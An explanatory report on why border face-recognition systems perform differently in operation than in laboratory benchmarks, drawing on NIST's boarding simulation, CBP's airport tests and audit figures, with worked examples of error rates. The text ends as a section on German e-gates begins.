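# Why AI systems perform differently in use than in laboratory tests: the case of border biometrics

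## How a face check at the border works and how it is tested

*Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 7* (Grother, Hom and colleagues, 2021) found that, in computer simulations of aircraft boarding, the best face recognition algorithms matched more than 99% of travellers to their photographs on file. GAO's *Facial Recognition* (2020) reports that when a test team examined the US system at three airports in May and June 2019, the cameras photographed only about 80% of the travellers on participating flights who should have been photographed.

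Border biometrics is the use of faces, fingerprints or irises to confirm who a traveller is. Officers have long compared travellers with their passport photos by eye, and automated systems make the same comparison in software. Governments want these systems partly to catch people travelling on someone else's document and partly to know who has left. US laws going back to 1996 require the government to match arrivals with departures to find overstays (visitors who remain after their permission runs out), and since 2004 the records have had to include biometrics.

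US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the agency that inspects travellers, tried handheld fingerprint readers and iris scanners before it settled on faces, in part because photographs of travellers already existed. It launched its matching service, the Traveler Verification Service (TVS), in 2017. By October 2026 CBP was matching faces on arrival at every US airport that receives international flights and on departure at 66 airports (McConvey, 2026, *CBP face biometrics reach 1B travelers checked in 25 years since 9/11*). A rule in effect since 26 December 2025 allows the government to photograph all non-citizens as they enter or leave (GAO, *Collection of Biometric Data from Aliens Upon Entry to and Departure*). The European Union's Entry/Exit System (EES), which records the faces and fingerprints of non-EU short-stay visitors, has been fully in force since 10 April 2026.

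Two American bodies supply much of the evidence on how well such systems work. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government laboratory where Grother and his colleagues work, has studied the accuracy of face recognition algorithms since 2000. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. European authorities also rely mainly on NIST's results, according to *Independent Evaluation of Biometric Technology in the EU*, a policy brief from eu-LISA, the agency that runs the EU's border databases.

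### One traveller at an e-gate, another at a US departure gate

An e-gate is a self-service barrier that reads a passport and checks its holder's face. A traveller lays her passport on a reader, which copies the photograph from the chip inside (a better picture than the printed one), and a camera in the gate photographs her. Software turns each image into a template, a set of numbers that represents the face, and compares the templates to produce a similarity score. If the score exceeds the match threshold, the gate opens. If not, an officer looks at her and her passport and decides. This is verification, or one-to-one (1:1) matching, in which the system checks only whether she is the person the passport identifies.

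Developers treat their templates as trade secrets, no standard governs the scale of the score, and a score of 80 does not mean an 80% chance of a match. *State of the Art in Biometrics*, a set of NIST symposium slides by Grother, Ngan and Watson, gives the example of two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. An algorithm from Idemia scored the pair at 7,438.78, and one from its competitor Paravision scored it at 0.38308. Both were strong matches, since fewer than one in two million comparisons of different people would score as high on either algorithm's scale. A score has meaning only when compared with a threshold, which the system's owner chooses.

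When a visitor flies home from the United States, the airline sends CBP the manifest, its list of passengers. Six hours before departure, TVS looks up photographs of the people on the list from earlier border inspections, visas, passports and other government encounters. It builds a gallery of templates from these photographs and updates it if the airline adds passengers. At the gate, a camera that the airline or airport has bought takes the visitor's picture. TVS compares this live image with everyone in the gallery and ranks the candidates by score. In a sample list from the NIST slides, a candidate called Addis scores 0.82 and the runner-up, Bob, scores 0.44. With a threshold of 0.6, for example, the system would identify the person at the camera as Addis, whether or not that was correct.

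This is identification, or one-to-many (1:N) matching. The visitor does not claim an identity, and her face replaces her boarding pass. A blue or green light shows the gate agent whether TVS found a match. A match lets her board and gives CBP a biometric record of her departure. If repeated attempts fail, the agent checks her passport by hand, and CBP has only the manifest as evidence that she left, as it did before the cameras were installed.

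US airport arrivals checks use both kinds of matching in sequence, as described in *CBP Complied with Facial Recognition Policies to Identify International Travelers at Airports* (2022), an audit by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general. TVS first searches a gallery. If it finds no match, the officer scans the passport chip and TVS tries a 1:1 match. If that also fails and the traveller is 14 or older, the officer must send them to secondary inspection, a longer interview and document check. Between May 2019 and September 2021, CBP processed 51.1 million arriving air travellers with this system. Officers referred about 23,000 of them for a facial mismatch, roughly one in 2,200, and CBP identified 39 impostors. Most of the referrals were therefore probably genuine travellers whom the software had failed to recognise, though the auditors cautioned that their analysis could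 not account for impostors whom the software or secondary inspection had missed.

### The ways a check can fail

Matching software can accept the wrong person or reject the right one. Each error has one name in verification and another in identification. A traveller can also leave the process before matching begins. The measures of these outcomes differ mainly in their denominators.

| Measure | What it counts | Out of |
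|---|---|---|
| False match rate (FMR) | comparisons the system wrongly accepts | comparisons between two different people |
| False non-match rate (FNMR) | comparisons the system wrongly rejects | comparisons of a person with their own record |
| False positive identification rate (FPIR) | searches that return someone | searches by people who are not in the gallery |
| False negative identification rate (FNIR) | searches whose top candidate is the wrong person or scores below the threshold | searches by people who are in the gallery |
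| Failure to enrol | travellers with no usable stored record | travellers who should have one |
| Failure to capture | travellers with no usable live image | travellers who should be photographed |
| Capture rate | travellers whose photograph reaches the system | travellers who should be photographed |
| End-to-end confirmation rate | travellers the system correctly confirms | all travellers who should be checked |

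CBP often quotes a "true acceptance rate", which is 100% minus the false negative rate.

Moving the threshold makes one kind of matching error less common and the other more common. The invented scores below are for eight people at an e-gate, four with their own passports and four with somebody else's.

| Who holds the passport | Score | Threshold at 50 | Threshold at 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | 94 | accepted | accepted |
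| Owner | 83 | accepted | accepted |
| Owner | 71 | accepted | accepted |
| Owner | 58 | accepted | rejected (error) |
| Impostor | 66 | accepted (error) | rejected |
| Impostor | 41 | rejected | rejected |
| Impostor | 29 | rejected | rejected |
| Impostor | 12 | rejected | rejected |
| FNMR | | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| FMR | | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

No threshold classifies all eight people correctly, because one owner scored lower than one impostor. A threshold of 60 would get both wrong. An FNMR therefore means little without the FMR at the same threshold. A threshold set using one group of faces may also give different error rates on another.

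Gallery size matters too. If the software compares a live image separately with each of N people in the gallery, every comparison is another chance of a false match, and Grother and colleagues give the standard formula in their boarding study:

FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N, which is close to N × FMR when the FMR is very small.

One test simulated departure gates set so that one in 3,333 searches for people not in the gallery would wrongly return a match. This rate is called the false positive identification rate (FPIR). With 420 passengers in the gallery, it requires a false match rate (FMR) for each comparison of about one in 1.4 million. At an airport security checkpoint with 42,000 people in the gallery, the same FPIR requires an FMR of about one in 140 million. These figures assume that the FPIR is roughly the FMR multiplied by the gallery size, which does not hold for some algorithms that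 adjust their scores to the size of the gallery.

The system may also match a passenger to someone else on the same flight. This counts as a miss in FNIR because the right person was not the top match, but the testing standards had no separate rate for it when Grother and his colleagues wrote. It can cause a second failure when the other passenger reaches the camera, because the system may reject them if their identity has already been used. Grother saw such errors when he watched boarding at five airports in June 2019. He also saw cameras pick up airline staff near the gate and match them to passengers.

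Repeat attempts also make the figures harder to interpret. Suppose 100 enrolled passengers each try the camera once, ten fail, and eight of those ten succeed on a second try. The system has run 110 searches and 12 of them failed, an FNIR of 10.9%, but it failed to identify only two of the 100 passengers. The boarding study counts failures per search because NIST had only the photographs and no record of who had tried twice.

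Travellers drop out before matching for ordinary reasons. A first-time visitor may have no earlier photograph, and a recent marriage or a typing error can put a name on the manifest that isn't linked to any stored picture. Sunglasses can stop a camera from finding a face. Some cameras also check the quality of each picture and refuse poor ones. According to the NIST slides, a camera with no quality check never fails to capture, but its bad pictures raise the FNMR later, while a stricter camera lowers the FNMR by rejecting more pictures before matching. Two airports with equally troublesome cameras could therefore publish quite different match rates.

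The FNIR can be low even when the system fails to confirm many passengers. On a hypothetical flight with 100 passengers to check, two have no stored photograph and the camera misses ten others. The software receives live images of the remaining 88 and matches 87 of them. Its FNIR is one in 88, or 1.1%, so a supplier could fairly call the software 99% accurate, but the end-to-end confirmation rate, which counts all 100 passengers, is 87%.

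Fingerprint checks follow the same steps, with a finger on a sensor instead of a face in front of a camera, and the same kinds of error rate apply. They wrongly reject very young and elderly travellers more often than others. Very young travellers' ridges are too fine for ordinary sensors to resolve, while elderly travellers have less elastic skin and may have arthritis that stops them laying a finger flat.

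### Three kinds of test

The international standard for biometric performance testing, ISO/IEC 19795, distinguishes three kinds of evaluation, which differ in how much the tester controls.

A technology evaluation runs every algorithm on the same stored photographs, so any difference in the results comes from the algorithms, and another laboratory with the same files could repeat the test exactly. It is cheap and scales to millions of comparisons, enough to measure very rare errors. Because the photographs already exist, the test cannot detect a camera that fails to take a picture or an agent who waves a family through. NIST's simulated boarding was a technology evaluation, even though its pictures came from real border crossings.

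In a scenario evaluation, volunteers walk through a mock checkpoint, such as the one at the Maryland Test Facility in the United States. The testers keep the site, equipment and group of volunteers the same, and can change the lighting or instructions to see the effect. This is the right test for studying how people interact with the cameras. However, no two runs are quite the same, and time and money usually limit the group to a few hundred volunteers, too few to reveal an error that affects one traveller in ten thousand.

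An operational evaluation tests the real system with its real users in the place where it is used. The tester deliberately controls very little, because local conditions are hard to imitate. But the tester lacks ground truth, the independently known correct answers needed to score the system's output. At a real border nobody can be sure who is an impostor, and the tester may never find out. Measuring can also change what is being measured, for instance if staff behave differently when observed.

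Most published accuracy figures come from technology evaluations. eu-LISA explains that an independent body would favour them because it can run them regularly on data already collected, whereas the other two kinds of evaluation depend on a particular application and need more money and staff. The agency adds that the test data must resemble the data the system will process in use in terms of image quality, the mix of people, how the equipment captures them and the surroundings. A mismatch between the two is called distribution shift.

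### What "the gap" can mean

People may mean any of three things by a gap between laboratory and field results, and each needs a different remedy.

The same step may have a different error rate in the laboratory and at the border. Software compares a live image with a stored one in both places, but the FNIR differs because the pictures or the people do. Better cameras or algorithms can help here. The error rate may be higher in the laboratory. NIST had no passport or visa photographs for its simulated galleries and used poorer pictures from arrivals halls, which probably made its error estimates too high for a system that holds passport and visa photographs. But airline staff had sometimes steered very tall or very short travellers, and those with children, away from the cameras. If such people are missing from NIST's collection, its estimates are too low.

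The system may lose travellers at a step that the laboratory test did not include. The 80% capture figure from 2019 reflects such a loss, and a perfect matching algorithm would not have raised it.

Another possibility is that the laboratory and the operator answered different questions. Grother and colleagues say their results do not answer the question "how well does a particular TVS work", because they tested prototype algorithms on pooled photographs and could not reconstruct any actual flight. Their results also cannot show which camera an airline should buy, or whether face recognition finds more overstays than matching names and dates of birth does.

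The 97% figure shows how easily such questions are confused. A 2007 US law called for verifying the exits of 97% of travellers. In NIST's simulations, almost all the algorithms exceeded 97%, but only travellers with a photograph at both ends were counted. CBP's test team applied the figure to the share of travellers photographed, and the system fell short. CBP officials told GAO in 2020 that full deployment meant being able to process 97% of the travellers concerned, whether or not the airlines did so. GAO reported that by July 2022 the officials were planning to drop the capture target, because airlines take part voluntarily and CBP lacks the staff to watch the cameras at every gate.

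## What laboratory benchmarks report

NIST's ongoing benchmark is the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE). Until 2023 it was called the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT), and older results such as the boarding study are still labelled FRVT. According to NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations*, the agency split the old programme in two to make its scope clearer. FRTE kept the tests that establish who someone is, and the other programme took over the tests that analyse images, for instance by grading their quality.

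### How NIST runs the test

Developers send NIST compiled programs, which it can run but cannot inspect. NIST (2020) describes the entries as prototypes from the research laboratories of mostly commercial suppliers. NIST keeps its test photographs secret, so developers cannot tune their software to them. Entry is free and open to developers from any country, and NIST intends to keep the 1:1 track open indefinitely. In October 2026 the track's main table held one algorithm from each of 451 developers, according to *FRTE 1:1 Verification*, a page summarising NIST's results by the supplier Neurotechnology.

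The photographs come from real government work. Mugshots of more than a million people in the United States are the cleanest set, since police take them in controlled conditions. Visa photographs are also good, though some are scans of paper prints. Border photographs are worse, which NIST attributes to the short time and awkward surroundings in which officers take them. Officers use a webcam, sometimes against strong light, and the face may be turned or partly out of frame. The eyes are on average 38 pixels apart, compared with 69 in the visa set. The fourth set comes from kiosks, where nobody supervises the camera. Many travellers' heads tilt downward, and other people's faces appear in the background of some pictures.

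To score an algorithm, NIST fixes the false match rate (FMR) and then measures the false non-match rate (FNMR). Suppose it compares 10 million pairs of photographs of different people. To fix the FMR at one in a million, it sets the threshold at the tenth-highest score among those pairs. It then compares pairs of photographs of the same person and counts how many score below the threshold. If 19 in 10,000 do, the FNMR is 0.19%. NIST sets a separate threshold for each algorithm, so it can compare algorithms whose suppliers use different scoring scales. It pairs different people only if they are of the same sex, which makes the test harder than pairing people at random.

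A second track tests 1:N searches in galleries of up to 12 million people. It reports two kinds of accuracy that a buyer could easily confuse, and NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* separates them by use. Accuracy by rank measures only whether the right person appears near the top of the candidate list, which suits a police investigation, where a human reviews the candidates. Accuracy at a high threshold requires a strong match score, which suits aircraft boarding, where false positives must be rare and people seldom step in. An algorithm can rank the right traveller first but give her a score too low to let her board.

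Suppliers tend to advertise their benchmark rankings. In August 2026 IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it ranked first in every type of mugshot search and in the visa-border search, which NIST (2021) defines as comparing a photograph from an airport immigration lane with a gallery of formal portraits. A ranking helps to compare suppliers, but it does not show how many of an airport's travellers the software will miss.

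### Results in October 2026

The figures below are NIST's 1:1 results as Neurotechnology copied them on 19 October 2026. Each percentage is a false non-match rate (FNMR), so lower is better. The best results in different rows may come from different developers. Each median covers all developers with a score in that row.

| Photographs compared | FMR fixed at | Best | Neurotechnology-021 | Median |
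|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mugshot with mugshot | 1 in 100,000 | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.44% |
| Mugshots taken 12 or more years apart | 1 in 100,000 | 0.19% | 0.23% | 0.61% |
| Visa with border | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.14% | 0.19% | 0.78% |
| Visa with border, heads turned 45° or more from each other | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.24% | 0.96% | 3.85% |
| Border with border | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.28% | 0.35% | 4.70% |
| Border with kiosk | 1 in 100,000 | 3.34% | 3.78% | 13.17% |

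One program, neurotechnology-021, rejects 0.19% of genuine pairs when it compares visa with border photographs and 3.78%, about twenty times as many, when it compares border with kiosk photographs. The real difference is probably larger, because NIST allows a false match rate of one in 100,000 in the kiosk test but only one in a million in the visa test. At the stricter rate, the program would reject more genuine travellers in the kiosk test.

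The quality of the photographs also changes how much the choice of supplier matters. When one of the two photographs is a visa portrait, the median developer's software makes five to six times as many errors as the best developer's. When both are border photographs, it makes about seventeen times as many. With kiosk photographs the ratio drops to four, because even the best software fails to match one genuine pair in thirty. Some of those photographs may show too little of the face for any algorithm to use.

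A supplier with the best software could correctly quote an accuracy of either 99.86% or 96.66% from the same table. No row in the table reproduces the conditions at an e-gate, which compares a good portrait from a passport chip with a live picture taken without an officer's supervision. The visa-border row uses the same kind of stored photograph as an e-gate, and the kiosk row uses a live photograph closer to the kind an e-gate takes.

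In *Face Recognition*, a set of slides from June, Grother (2026) asked whether face recognition is now solved. He answered that a search will succeed every time if the algorithm is a recent leading one, the person is in the database, the stored photograph is not too old, nobody has manipulated the image, and the image stays within what he calls the "capture envelope", the range of pose, lighting, sharpness and so on in which the software should work. One slide gives the limits for head position as about five degrees of turning or nodding and eight of tilting.

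Current software often works far outside those limits. Grother put a 2004 portrait of himself in a gallery with 12 million other people and searched it with ten algorithms. A search using a 2014 photograph taken in full profile still returned the portrait as the top candidate with a high score. He attributes the remaining errors to very poor images, ageing over long periods, children and injuries. He also says that NIST's benchmarks are not meant to certify products or make purchasing decisions.

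Old software is a separate risk. Two algorithms from 2014 failed to match two photographs of John Lennon that current algorithms match strongly. One of them, from Cogent, gave the pair such a low score that nearly half of all comparisons between different people would score at least as high.

### The 2021 airport simulation

In the boarding study, Grother and colleagues tried to simulate a departure gate. The Department of Homeland Security had given NIST photographs of travellers entering and leaving the United States, with the departure photographs dating from 2018 and the first four months of 2019. For each simulated flight, the team built a gallery of 420 people, a plausible load for a large twin-aisle jet, from photographs taken on earlier arrivals. All 420 held travel documents from the same region of the world, because real flights also have an uneven mix of passengers. A flight to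 Japan carries more East Asian passengers than a random sample would.

NIST built 567 such galleries and searched each one with the whole collection of departure photographs. The study's summary gives the size of that collection as 132,931 photographs, but its methods section gives 127,258, of 123,075 people. At most 420 of those people belonged on any one flight, and NIST calculated the miss rate (FNIR) from their searches. It used searches for everyone else, who was not in the gallery, to set the threshold. There were about 72 million of these searches for each algorithm across all the flights, and NIST set the threshold at the 21,575th-highest score, so that one search in 3,333 returned a false match.

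At that rate, about one person would get through if eight planeloads of people with no right to board tried to pass the camera. The team notes that access control systems conventionally let through one such person in 10,000. A stricter setting would have raised the miss rates, slightly for some algorithms and substantially for others.

NIST tested 29 algorithms that developers submitted between mid-2018 and April 2021. The table gives the FNIR for four of them. The figure in brackets is the number of flights, out of 567, on which the software recognised every passenger.

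| Algorithm and date of submission | 420 people, one photograph each | 420 people, about six photographs each | 42,000 people, one photograph each |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisionLabs-10, February 2021 | 0.13% (428) | 0.02% (545) | 0.61% (177) |
| CloudWalk-HR-0, February 2021 | 0.18% (393) | 0.03% (528) | 0.43% (265) |
| Microsoft-6, October 2018 | 0.71% (155) | 0.23% (361) | 3.21% (3) |
| NEC-3, October 2018 | 1.29% (66) | 0.99% (111) | 1.78% (30) |

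VisionLabs-10 was the most accurate at the gate. NEC-3 also matters because NEC supplied the matching software that the US government was using. NEC-3's success rate with one photograph was 98.7%, which leaves an average of five or six people unrecognised on a flight with 420 passengers. On the worst simulated flight, it missed 16. VisionLabs-10 never missed more than four, and most often missed none.

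Storing several photographs of each person helped every algorithm in the table, but it cut the misses of VisionLabs-10 by about five-sixths and those of NEC-3 by only a quarter. Grother and colleagues suggest that the way they loaded the galleries may have put NEC-3 at a disadvantage. NIST usually gives an algorithm all of a person's photographs together, so that it can combine them. In this test it gave them one at a time, as operators do, and the software stored each as a separate template. In practice the benefit goes mainly to foreign visitors, because the US service adds their recent border photographs to its galleries but not those of American travellers. The gallery therefore often holds only one picture of a citizen.

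The study also shows that accuracy rankings can change with the kind of photograph. In NIST's 2018 test on large collections of mugshots, NEC-2 and NEC-3 were the most accurate algorithms, and in 2021 they were still among the top five on that benchmark. On the poorer pictures from airports, a Microsoft algorithm of the same age missed about half as many passengers as NEC-3. An agency that had chosen its supplier from the mugshot results would not have chosen the best one for its gates.

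### From 420 travellers to 42,000

The last column of the table represents a different use. Airports would like a traveller's face to replace the boarding pass at security and in lounges as well as at the gate. The gallery would then have to hold everyone expected in the building over several hours. NIST modelled this by adding 41,580 other people to each flight's gallery, which made the total somewhat higher than the number of international passengers who passed through a large US airport in a day in 2019.

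The standard formula for the FPIR shows the effect of this growth. A stranger fails to match a given person in the gallery with probability 1 − f, where f is the FMR. If the comparisons are independent, the stranger matches none of the N people in the gallery with probability (1 − f)^N, so the FPIR is 1 − (1 − f)^N.

Multiplying out the bracket gives

(1 − f)^N = 1 − Nf + N(N − 1)f²/2 − …

When N × FMR is far below 1, FPIR ≈ N × FMR, because the later terms in the expansion are too small to matter. With 420 passengers and an FMR of one in 1.4 million, N × FMR is 0.0003 and the next term is about 0.000000045.

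If the gallery size N rises from 420 to 42,000, the false match rate (FMR) must fall by a factor of 100 to keep the false positive identification rate (FPIR) at one in 3,333. If an operator enlarged the gallery this much without changing the threshold, the FPIR would rise to about 3%, and one in 34 people who are not in the gallery would be falsely matched to someone in it.

Raising the threshold causes more genuine travellers to be rejected, but the increase varies widely between algorithms. The rejection rate rose from 0.18% to 0.43% for CloudWalk-HR-0, and from 2.02% to 31.93% for Neurotechnology-7, a 2019 entry. Microsoft-6 clearly outperformed NEC-3 at the gate but did worse at the checkpoint, because NEC-3 loses few genuine matches as its threshold rises. With 420 people in the gallery, 26 of the 29 algorithms missed fewer than 3% of searches, compared with only 14 of the 28 that NIST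 ran with 42,000.

NEC-3 and Idemia's algorithms are among those that adjust their scores to the size of the gallery, so their FPIR stays roughly constant and the owner does not have to reset the threshold. This saves work and prevents mistakes, but NEC-3's miss rate still rose from 1.29% to 1.78% in the larger search. The formula also does not account for the fact that two strangers of the same sex, age and origin are more likely to match than two picked at random.

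### Why the estimates may be too high or too low

Grother and colleagues list the ways in which their simulation departs from the real service and, where they can, the direction of the error.

| Feature of the simulation | Likely effect on NIST's estimate of accuracy |
|---|---|
| Galleries held arrivals-hall photographs, not passport or visa portraits | too low for a system that has the portraits |
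| Departure photographs dated from 2018 and early 2019, before later cameras and better use of them | too low |
| Everyone in a 420-person gallery came from one region, which makes false matches more common | too low |
| Some algorithms were nearly three years old, and their developers had probably improved them | too low |
| Airline staff had steered very tall or short people and those with children away from the cameras | too high, if the collection lacks those people |
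| Operators may run software that re-scores or reorders the results of a search | could go either way |
| A few departure photographs seem to show people in vehicles, as at a land border | different from an airport's, direction not given |
| The departure photographs came from many cameras and airports, all pooled | less variation than between real flights |
| Some photographs might show an undetected attacker, for example in a mask | very small |

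Most of the entries with a clear direction suggest that a real matching service would do better than the simulation. The study is therefore a fairly cautious estimate of matching performance, but it does not account for travellers whom the camera never photographed. Failure to photograph travellers was the main shortfall in the 2019 test at three US airports.

On their visits to airports, the researchers saw that gates differed markedly in how they traded speed against picture quality. The simulation pooled photographs from good and bad gates and drew each flight's photographs from the mixture. The average rejection rate may be about right while a passenger at a badly lit gate faces a much higher chance of rejection. NIST could not separate the gates because it had no record of which camera or airport had produced each picture.

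The largest gap in the evidence is that NIST never had the algorithm that the US service was running. It tested NEC-3, a prototype that NEC sent to the benchmark. The "3" is only a sequence number, and NIST could not confirm that any prototype it had tested had ever gone into service. Developers sometimes use NIST's results to decide whether to turn a prototype into a product, so the tested version may differ from the one a government buys, or may never reach the market.

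The team saw two remedies. A border agency could send observers to its gates for exhaustive tests, or give a laboratory its operational algorithm and the photographs from its flights. NIST and its partners had planned a laboratory test of this kind for 2019, but it did not take place for several reasons, including the COVID-19 pandemic.

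## Error rates measured at working borders

NIST had to simulate flights, but border agencies can measure error rates on real ones. The most detailed figures they have published come from US departure gates in 2017 and 2019. Germany released results for its e-gates between 2010 and 2014.

### The 2019 test of US departure gates

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), CBP's parent department, requires an operational test before it fully deploys a large system. A test unit within CBP ran this test at the Detroit, Orlando and New York JFK airports from 20 May to 13 June 2019. The unit also used CBP's operating records and a simulation, so the results GAO published describe different groups of travellers over different periods.

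| Measure | Required | Result | Measured on |
|---|---|---|---|
| True acceptance rate | over 90% | 98% | travellers with a live photograph, on more than 1,800 flights over seven months |
| False acceptance rate | under 0.1% | 0.0092% | more than 600,000 travellers over four months, each compared with the gallery of a flight they were not on |
| Capture rate | 97% | about 80% | in-scope travellers on participating flights |
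| Availability | over 99.75% | 99.85% | matching attempts from April 2018 to June 2019 |
| Capacity in 15 minutes | 70 flights, 9,500 passengers | 804 flights, about 24,000 passengers | a simulation, because too few real flights boarded at once |

In-scope travellers are foreign nationals who must provide biometrics under US law. Most Canadians are exempt, as is anyone under 14 or over 79. Participating flights are those operated by airlines that had agreed to use the cameras.

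TVS matched 98% of photographed travellers to the right person. CBP required only 90%, so TVS would have passed even with almost five times as many failures. It wrongly matched about one traveller in 11,000, or roughly 55 people in the sample, whereas NIST had allowed one in 3,333 in its simulated gates. GAO reviewed the test documents and judged both accuracy results reliable.

An average over 1,800 flights can hide very poor results on some of them. In 2019, GAO staff watched five flights board at three airports. On one of these flights, TVS could not match about a quarter of the travellers even after repeated attempts. CBP traced the failures to the cameras and lighting at that gate.

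Capture was the only measure on which the system clearly failed. The test unit blamed the failure on camera outages, wrongly configured gates and airline staff who let some passengers skip the camera.

### What the rates mean for one flight

Suppose a flight has 420 in-scope travellers, as many people as NIST put in each simulated gallery. If the cameras photograph 80% of them, TVS receives 336 pictures. If it matches 98% of those, it confirms about 329 people, or 78% of the travellers. Of the 91 people it does not confirm, the cameras missed 84 and the software failed to match seven.

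| Capture rate | Match rate | Photographed | Confirmed | Not confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 98% | 336 | 329 | 91 |
| 80% | 99.9% | 336 | 336 | 84 |
| 97% | 98% | 407 | 399 | 21 |
| 97% | 99.9% | 407 | 407 | 13 |

Near-perfect matching software would confirm six or seven more people on this flight, while meeting the 97% capture requirement with the existing software would confirm 70 more. The gap is large because the capture rate can rise by twenty points and the matching rate by only two. Each point would confirm a similar number of people, about four for capture and three for matching.

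The 98% and the 80% come from different samples, so nobody measured the 78.4% directly. The people the cameras miss may also be harder to match, for example because they use wheelchairs or are unusually tall. If so, better capture would lower the match rate. This is very unlikely to change the comparison, because capturing 97% of travellers would bring in 71 more people, and TVS would have to fail on more than nine in ten of them for the software upgrade to be the better choice.

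GAO defines the 98% as a share of travellers with a live picture, but does not say whether the test unit left out travellers with no stored photograph. If it did, and they made up 3% of travellers, TVS would confirm about 319 people instead of 329.

### The test director's assessment

CBP's test unit rated the departure system "effective with limitations". The system met four of the nine measures of effectiveness and failed the one for capture. The unit did not evaluate the other four, which included supporting enforcement and identifying overstays. Programme officials said they had written these two into the requirements before they fully understood what the system could do, and they later assigned both jobs to other CBP systems.

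The DHS director of test and evaluation then reviewed the results, as departmental policy requires. In December 2019 he found that the gates collected biometrics accurately and efficiently, as the law required, but brought no clear, measurable benefit to CBP's existing work at airports. Officers were generally not at the gates. TVS could notify them when a traveller did not match, but they had nothing to act on, since a failed match is not in itself a sign of wrongdoing.

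The director would normally have rated such a system "not operationally effective". Instead he created a new category, "potential to be operationally effective". He reasoned that a face match changes a departure record from "reported", which is based on the airline's information, to "confirmed". Better records could help analysts find overstays later. DHS approved full deployment the same month.

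The system's value therefore depends on how many records it upgrades. At the 2019 rates, more than one in five in-scope travellers on participating flights would have kept a "reported" record, and flights without cameras added more. According to CBP's *Collection of Biometric Data From Aliens Upon Entry* (2025), the government estimated that 853,955 people who had arrived by air or sea overstayed in the 2022 financial year, 3.67% of arrivals. Departure records with gaps several times that rate cannot show on their own who has left, so analysts still need the airlines' manifests.

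### The 2017 pilot at nine airports

The pilot two years earlier was more useful to officers because they operated most of the cameras and checked passengers who did not match. *Progress Made, but CBP Faces Challenges Implementing a Biometric Capability* (2018), an audit by the DHS Office of Inspector General, reports that between February and November 2017 CBP officers identified 240 people suspected of having entered the country illegally. Facial recognition also confirmed 105,000 departures by foreign visitors, including nearly 1,300 overstays.

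CBP had expected the pilot to process more than two million passengers on 4,600 flights in 2017, but it processed about 220,000 on 587 flights.

CBP reported two success rates. The technical match rate covers only passengers aged 14 to 79 who had both a live photograph and one in the gallery. The confirmation rate covers all passengers in the pilot. From August to December, the technical match rate averaged 98% and the confirmation rate 85%. The auditors also published the other losses, so readers can check whether multiplying the separate rates, as in the example of the 420 travellers, gives the confirmation rate. About 99% of passengers had a gallery photograph.

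| Month in 2017 | Not photographed | Technical match rate | Confirmation rate expected from multiplying | Confirmation rate reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | not given | 98.6% | – | 87.3% |
| September | 5% | 99.3% | 93.4% | 86.5% |
| October | 14% | 98.9% | 84.2% | 83.8% |
| November | not given | 97.3% | – | 84.2% |
| December | 15% | 98.1% | 82.6% | 82.7% |

The method is accurate to within half a percentage point for October and December, but seven points too high for September. The error is probably in the September capture figure, because the confirmation rate hardly differed from August's. If the cameras had missed 12% of passengers instead of 5%, the September figures would agree. The auditors saw a worsening trend in the rise from 5% to 15%, but part of that rise may come from the way CBP counted in September.

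The share of passengers the cameras missed varied far more between airports than between months. In December it was 1.9% in Miami, 3% at Houston Hobby and 26% in Boston. The differences between airports also changed over time. Between October and December the share fell from 22% to 3% at Houston Hobby and rose from 4% to 21% at Chicago O'Hare. A test at three airports over a few weeks, like the one in 2019, could easily have given a different capture rate at other airports or in another month. Between January and November, more than 220 flights left with fewer than 75% of their passengers confirmed.

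Matching errors also varied by age. Passengers under 29 made up 18% of travellers but 36% of those whose photographs did not match. Those over 70 made up 4% of travellers and 10% of the failures. If 2% of all passengers failed to match, the rate was about 4% for the younger group, 5% for the older group and 1.4% for everyone in between. CBP attributed this partly to old gallery photographs.

The DHS OIG audit lists two inconsistent figures for TVS without reconciling them. In December TVS reportedly failed to match 0.5% of passengers to their own photographs, which CBP called the false reject rate. But the technical match rate was 98.1%, which leaves 1.9% unmatched, almost four times as many. CBP may have counted a false reject only when both pictures were good enough to compare. A reader who saw only the 0.5% would think the software much better than one who saw only the 98.1%.

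### Newer US figures

According to IT Dashboard's *CBP*, a federal page on the programme's spending and performance, the most recent match rate, from September 2024, was 97% of in-scope travellers at departure gates, against a target of 96%. The rate covers only travellers who had both a gallery photograph and a usable live one. The page also reports that 3% of in-scope travellers had no photograph for the gallery, excluding citizens of countries whose photographs CBP does not keep.

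Given these two figures, TVS would confirm only about 94% of travellers (0.97 × 0.97), or 395 people on a flight of 420, even if the cameras took a usable picture of everyone and the 3% applied at departure gates.

The page gives no capture rate. It reports that the departure system processed about 4.7 million people in February 2025, but CBP counts a person as processed only when TVS returns a match or a failure to match, so the total leaves out people who walked past the camera without being photographed. In October 2025 CBP said the departure system was operating at select locations, mainly through partnerships with airlines, and was expected to cover all commercial airports and seaports within three to five years.

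Error rates look much lower for arrivals than for departures. In the DHS OIG audit, which covered May 2019 to September 2021, officers referred one arriving air traveller in 2,200 for a facial mismatch, while TVS failed to match about one in 50 of those it photographed at departure gates. The two figures measure different things, because officers refer only arriving travellers who fail both the gallery search and the passport comparison. If each step failed 2% of people independently, both would fail 0.04%, or one in 2,500, which is close to the referral rate.

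The figures may be close partly by chance. Both steps use the same live photograph, so a bad picture could cause both to fail. Not every traveller has a readable chip, and officers could override a mismatch until CBP changed the system, so there may have been fewer referrals than failures. Still, a second comparison with a different stored photograph probably explains much of the gap between arrivals and departures. Supervision by an officer explains another part, since arriving travellers cannot skip the check to save time.

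Dividing the 39 impostors listed by DHS OIG by the 51.1 million travellers in the audit would not give the rate at which impostors try to enter. The earliest of the 39 is dated 26 September 2020, about sixteen months after the audit period began. Air travel collapsed for part of that time, but it had been normal until early 2020. In CBP's own covert tests between November 2018 and August 2019, officers did not always recognise testers posing as impostors.

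### European e-gates

Germany began testing its EasyPASS e-gates at Frankfurt airport in 2009, with one officer monitoring four gates. The gates check the passport first, then the face.

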